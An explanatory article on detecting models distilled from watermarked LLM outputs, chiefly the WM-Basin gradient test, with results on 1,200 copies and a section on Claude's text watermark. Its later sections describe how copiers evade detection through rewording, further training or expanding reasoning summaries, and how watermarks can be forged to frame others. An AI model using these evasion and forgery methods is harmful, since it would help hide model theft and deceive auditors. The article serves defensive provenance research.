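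$$\Delta_{\text{wm}} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \frac{\langle \Delta_{\text{total}}, \Delta_{\text{task}} \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{task}} \rVert^2}\, \Delta_{\text{task}}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two changes have in common, which is mostly learning to do the task.

Chang and colleagues then moved the marked copy's weights in small steps and ran the open-weight test from 2024 at each point. A small step along $\Delta_{\text{wm}}$ made the watermark undetectable, but it stayed detectable after much larger steps along $\Delta_{\text{task}}$. They call the region of weights where the watermark stays detectable a watermark basin, and they expect later training to move a copy mostly in directions that keep it inside the basin.

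They mapped the basin for only one copy and one key. The expectation is still reasonable, because two unrelated changes to a model with billions of weights are almost always nearly at right angles.

### From text to gradients

An owner who lacks access to the suspect model's weights uses a probe, a small unmarked model that the owner controls. Chang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the probe. They added an adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights), trained it briefly on about 450 unmarked answers from the source model, and froze it.

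The owner sends the suspect a prompt $x$, receives an answer $y$, and computes the gradient

$$g(x, y) = \nabla_{\theta} \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ is the adapter's weights. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction of change that would make the probe more likely to write this answer. The owner doesn't make the change. Averaging the gradients over all the suspect's answers gives a single list, $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$.

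The source model then answers a different set of 512 prompts, once using the real watermark key and once using each of 999 decoy keys, which are random keys the owner has never used in the service. For each key $k$, the owner averages the gradients of those answers into a list $\Delta_k$. A fixed random projection shortens every list to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them.

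A copy has picked up some of the word preferences that the real key produces, so $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$ should point slightly more towards the real key's list than towards the decoys'. But all the lists already point in much the same direction, because they all come from worked solutions to mathematics problems. The owner therefore collects answers from 43 public models that never trained on the marked text, and finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most. If these directions are the columns of $U$, the owner removes them from every list and compares what is left:

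$$\tilde\Delta = (I - UU^{\top})\,\Delta, \qquad S(k) = \cos(\tilde\Delta_{\text{sus}}, \tilde\Delta_k)$$

Suppose each list has three numbers, and the first is the shared part. The suspect's list is $(10, 1, 0)$, the real key's is $(10, 1, 1)$ and a decoy's is $(10, -1, 1)$. The suspect's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the real key and 0.975 with the decoy, which are hard to tell apart. Without the first number, the similarities are 0.71 and −0.71.

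Removing the shared directions also prevents false accusations. Without this step, at a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked test cases, the worst twentieth of the keys flagged at least 38 per cent. For a window of 1, the step raised the share of copies detected at that threshold from 70.2 to 91.7 per cent.

### Ranking the real key among decoys

There is no natural threshold for $S(k)$, because its size depends on the probe, the prompts and the suspect. The owner instead compares the real key $k^*$ with $M$ decoys:

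$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)\}}{M + 1}$$

The numerator is the real key's rank. If the suspect has no connection with the source model, the real key is just another random key, equally likely to take any of the $M + 1$ ranks. With 999 decoys, the p-value is 1/1000 if the real key ranks first and 5/1000 if four decoys score at least as high.

With $M$ decoys, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(M + 1)$, however strong the watermark is. An owner needs 99 decoys to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001. Processing each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, or about 450 hours for all 1,000 keys. A p-value of one in a million would need 999,999 decoys and roughly 450,000 hours, so meeting DAWN's standard of $2^{-64}$ is impractical. The owner can reuse the same 1,000 lists for every suspect, so each new suspect adds only about 1.6 hours of computing and the cost of the queries.

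The false-positive guarantee holds on average over randomly drawn keys, but an owner normally has one key. Chang and colleagues checked 1,000 keys against the 43 unmarked models, each sampled at three temperatures, with a threshold of 5 per cent. The median key gave false positives in 4.3 per cent of cases, but a tenth of the keys gave them in 9.9 per cent or more, and the worst key in 23 to 26 per cent. With this many keys and models, the worst key's rate would rarely exceed 13.5 per cent by chance alone. Before accusing anyone, an owner should measure how often their key flags unmarked models.

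### Results on 1,200 copies

The source model was the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used to test TextSeal, which was also the default watermark. For each window length, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 copies, 50 from each of 24 starting models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Each copy trained on about 1,900 correct solutions to math problems.

The owner sent each suspect model 1,900 other problems from the same collection and scored the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens per model. Those tokens were mostly reasoning, which the copies wrote out in full. A company that shows customers only a summary of its model's reasoning would give the owner less to test.

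The table shows the percentage of copies detected at p-value thresholds of 5, 1 and 0.1 per cent.

| Window | WM-Basin: 5 / 1 / 0.1% | Older test: 5 / 1 / 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 / 86 / 79 | 71 / 52 / 29 |
| 2 | 86 / 78 / 66 | 52 / 29 / 12 |
| 3 | 80 / 65 / 45 | 20 / 7 / 1.3 |

These figures are for the plain version of the older test, which gives every scored token the same weight. In a separate comparison on 50 copies, giving more weight to tokens where the source model had more choice raised the test's detection rate at the 0.1 per cent threshold from 28 to 60 per cent for a window of 1. With a window of 3, the rate stayed at 2 per cent, while WM-Basin detected 84 per cent of the copies, so WM-Basin's advantage is clearest with longer windows.

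WM-Basin also found SynthID-Text watermarks in settings where other tests had missed them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained copies on 200,000 answers marked with SynthID-Text and tested a million tokens at a time. The watermark was unmistakable with a window of 1, but their test found no sign of it with a window of 2, where the median p-value was 0.58. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, WM-Basin detected 98 per cent of SynthID-Text copies with a window of 2 and 78 per cent with a window of 3. The two groups used different models and training data, but the older test also did poorly when Chang and colleagues ran it themselves, with detection rates of 0 and 4 per cent.

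Detection rates varied with the source model. WM-Basin detected 30 per cent of copies of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a window of 3. It detected all copies of a Llama model. The older test's detection rate ranged from 2 to 64 per cent. It was higher when the copies repeated themselves more often, since repeated phrases give the test more matching contexts to score.

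Chang and colleagues conclude that WM-Basin mostly misses copies that failed to learn the task, so a thief can escape only by giving up the ability they wanted. Most of the results fit this, but some good copies also escape. With a window of 3 and the 0.1 per cent threshold, the test found at most 16 per cent of the copies from six starting models, and those copies still solved fewer than a fifth of school-level problems. Copies that started from Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 per cent of the problems, yet the test found only 24 per cent of those copies, compared with 92 per cent of copies that started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

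The older test did better on two starting models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. With a window of 1, it detected 88 per cent of the Gemma-2-2B copies at the strictest threshold, while WM-Basin detected 7 per cent. For Gemma-3-1B the figures were 14 and 2 per cent. An owner would have little reason to pursue these copies, because they had barely learned any mathematics. But the results show that a negative WM-Basin test doesn't rule out a watermark that token counts can detect.

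### Temperature, marked share and adapter size

Many interfaces let the customer set the temperature, and a thief who lowers it weakens the watermark because the key then has less influence on the output. With a window of 3 and a threshold of 1 per cent, WM-Basin detected 99 per cent of copies trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 1, 93 per cent at 0.7 and 51 per cent at 0.5. The owner's reference answers always stayed at a temperature of 1, because the owner would not know which temperature the thief had chosen. With a window of 1, the test still detected every copy at 0.5, while the older test's detection rate fell from 43 to 7 per cent.

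The watermark is harder to detect in a copy when few of its training answers are marked. Chang and colleagues kept the training set at 1,900 solutions and varied the share that carried the mark, again with a window of 3. WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the solutions were marked. It passed 90 per cent detection once three quarters were marked.

In Sander and colleagues' experiments, a marked share of 10 per cent was enough for the older test to reach a p-value below $10^{-5}$. Those copies trained on 100,000 answers, so 10,000 were marked rather than 190, and the watermark was stronger and had a shorter window. The share alone therefore doesn't determine whether a test will work. Nobody has reported running WM-Basin on a copy trained on, say, a million marked answers among ten million others, which would be closer to how a large company trains a model.

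The main experiments also used a training method that made detection easier. Chang and colleagues trained an adapter for each copy instead of all its weights, and they chose a large adapter, with a rank of 512. Rank measures how many independent directions of change an adapter allows. Lowering it to 16 cut detection at the 1 per cent threshold from 100 to 16 per cent. Small adapters are attractive to thieves with little hardware, though a well-funded company can train every weight. The number of passes over the data mattered less, and detection reached 78 per cent after a single pass.

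### Testing the wrong subject

WM-Basin works only if the owner chooses test prompts that resemble what the thief asked about. Chang and colleagues tested 100 copies trained on OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, using prompts from five subjects. For each subject they rebuilt the whole test, including the reference answers. The table gives the percentage of copies detected at the 1 per cent threshold.

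| Test prompts | WM-Basin, window 1 / 3 | Older test, window 1 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 100 / 83 | 49 / 12 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 74 / 38 | 49 / 7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14 / 10 | 13 / 3 |
| Programming | 5 / 4 | 19 / 2 |
| Conversation | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 |

The test can fail even on a different set of mathematics problems. With a window of 1, the older test did better on programming and conversation but still missed most of the copies. A negative result therefore means only that the owner found no mark in the subject tested.

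Query logs can help the owner choose which subjects to test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, the accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February focused tightly on particular abilities, such as coding with agents. An owner without such a clue can test many subjects, but each test then needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false positive rate down.

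### Further training after the copying

Further supervised training on unmarked text did the most damage. Chang and colleagues trained 100 copies for each window length on 1,900 programming and science solutions. With a window of 1 and a threshold of 5 per cent, WM-Basin then detected 3 per cent of the copies, which is no better than chance, while the older test detected 39 per cent. When they trained the copies on mathematics problems in eight languages instead, WM-Basin detected 33 per cent and the older test 63 per cent. With a window of 3, WM-Basin detected 6 per cent after the programming and science training and 21 per cent after the mathematics training.

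The thief loses little by training the copy further. Both kinds of training raised the copies' scores on school mathematics. On a harder set, training on the programming and science solutions lowered scores by one to four points, while training on the multilingual problems raised them. Developers often train a model in several stages, so a copy could lose its detectable mark without anyone trying to remove it.

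Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark stays in the weights even though it no longer shows in the text. They cite an open-weight test that still detected 92 to 100 per cent of these copies at the 5 per cent threshold, but that test used the exact answers the copies had trained on. They acknowledge in an appendix that the result shows the copies retain those answers, not that the watermark survives. When the test used other prompts, its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

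Reinforcement learning weakened detection much less. The researchers further trained groups of 10 to 20 copies on school mathematics, logic puzzles or following instructions, rewarding correct results. WM-Basin still detected every copy at the 5 per cent threshold and, with a window of 3, at least 93 per cent at the 1 per cent threshold. At the 0.1 per cent threshold it detected about half.

This is encouraging for owners, but the reward-based training moved the weights only about a tenth to a hundredth as far as the supervised training did. Rewarding correct answers doesn't push a copy to stop favoring one acceptable word over another, so the mark might also survive longer training, but the experiment didn't test that.

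### Why some other defences fail after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can undo a different kind of defence, one meant to weaken the copy rather than mark it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested antidistillation sampling, which alters the source model's answers so that a model trained on them performs poorly. They trained small copies on answers altered to different degrees. At first, all of these performed worse than a copy trained on unaltered answers. After reinforcement learning, the copies trained on lightly and moderately altered answers had almost caught up.

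Heavier alteration did lasting damage, but it reduced the source model's performance by 86 per cent, so no company could use it. Even light alteration reduced performance by 10 per cent, which Javaheri and colleagues consider too much for a real service.

This finding is consistent with the result for watermarks. Reinforcement learning rewards a copy for solving problems, so it directly repairs a copy that someone has deliberately made worse at solving them. A watermark doesn't cause this kind of damage, so the training has none to repair.

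A second result from Javaheri and colleagues could be a bigger problem for watermarks. Commercial services often hide a model's full reasoning and return only a summary, but the researchers found that a thief can have another model expand the summaries into full solutions and train a copy on those. After reinforcement learning, these copies did about as well as copies trained on the original reasoning. The other model writes most of the words in the expanded solutions, so they would presumably carry little of the source model's watermark, though the experiment did not include a watermark.

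### Removal and forgery

A thief who knows about the watermark can also remove it deliberately. Pan and colleagues tested three ways to remove favoured-list and SynthID-Text watermarks, using copies of two sizes. Without removal, the strongest marks gave median p-values below $10^{-80}$. Two of the three methods raised the median above 0.01 in every setting, so the owner would no longer have convincing evidence. With one of those two, the copies scored about as well on three standard tests as copies that still carried the mark. The thief needed neither the key nor access to the owner's detector.

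Rewording the source model's answers before training also works against WM-Basin, a test that came after that study. With a window of 3 and a threshold of 5 per cent, mild rewording lowered WM-Basin's detection rate from 100 to 90 per cent, and moderate rewording lowered it to 5 per cent. Copies trained on the reworded answers solved more than 77 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 68 to 69 per cent for copies trained on the original wording.

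Watermarks can also be forged. An, Park and colleagues (2025) showed in *DITTO* that an attacker can make one model write text that a detector attributes to another, for instance to make fake news look like the work of a trusted chatbot. The attacker needs only a large amount of the source model's watermarked text, not its key or token probabilities. A passage that carries a company's watermark may therefore have come from someone else's model. Gu and colleagues' Alpaca experiment had already shown that this can happen by accident, when a copy inherits the mark.

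Forgery does less damage to a claim that a model was copied than to a claim about who wrote a passage. A company has no reason to forge a rival's watermark into its own service, so a mark in answers collected directly from that service is still evidence against it. But the watermark's owner has to show that the answers came from that service. If a third party supplies them, they could have come from a different model set up to imitate the mark.

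An attacker could also add text with a forged watermark to public web pages that innocent developers use to train their models. Chang and colleagues say that a positive result establishes that the suspect trained on the source model's marked text, but even that claim fails if the watermark was forged. An owner would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the developer had queried the source model.

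### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the mark is meant to comply with the EU AI Act, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also cites the EU's transparency rules as the reason. Since 2 August, the European Union has required AI providers that serve its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic is one of about 190 signatories to a code of practice on how to do this. It applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region.

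The mark's stated purpose is to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a given text. Detecting copied models is a different use, and some of the mark's features would make that harder. The mark carries no information about the customer, so unlike DAWN's client lists, it could not identify the account used to obtain the copied answers. It is also sparser in code and factual passages, and the February allegations included a lot of coding. Anthropic says only that the key works together with "a few words that come before". The exact number matters a great deal for detecting copies, and Chang and colleagues tested no number above 3.

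According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now covers older models too, but six of them may not carry it reliably if the customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings. The detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. It checks pieces of text, and Anthropic warns that even for that purpose a positive result is not fully conclusive, because Claude may only have translated or corrected someone else's writing.

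No AI provider appears to have publicly used an inherited watermark to prove that a competitor copied its model. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's September allegations by the number of exchanges. Claude's watermark came too late to test those allegations or earlier ones.
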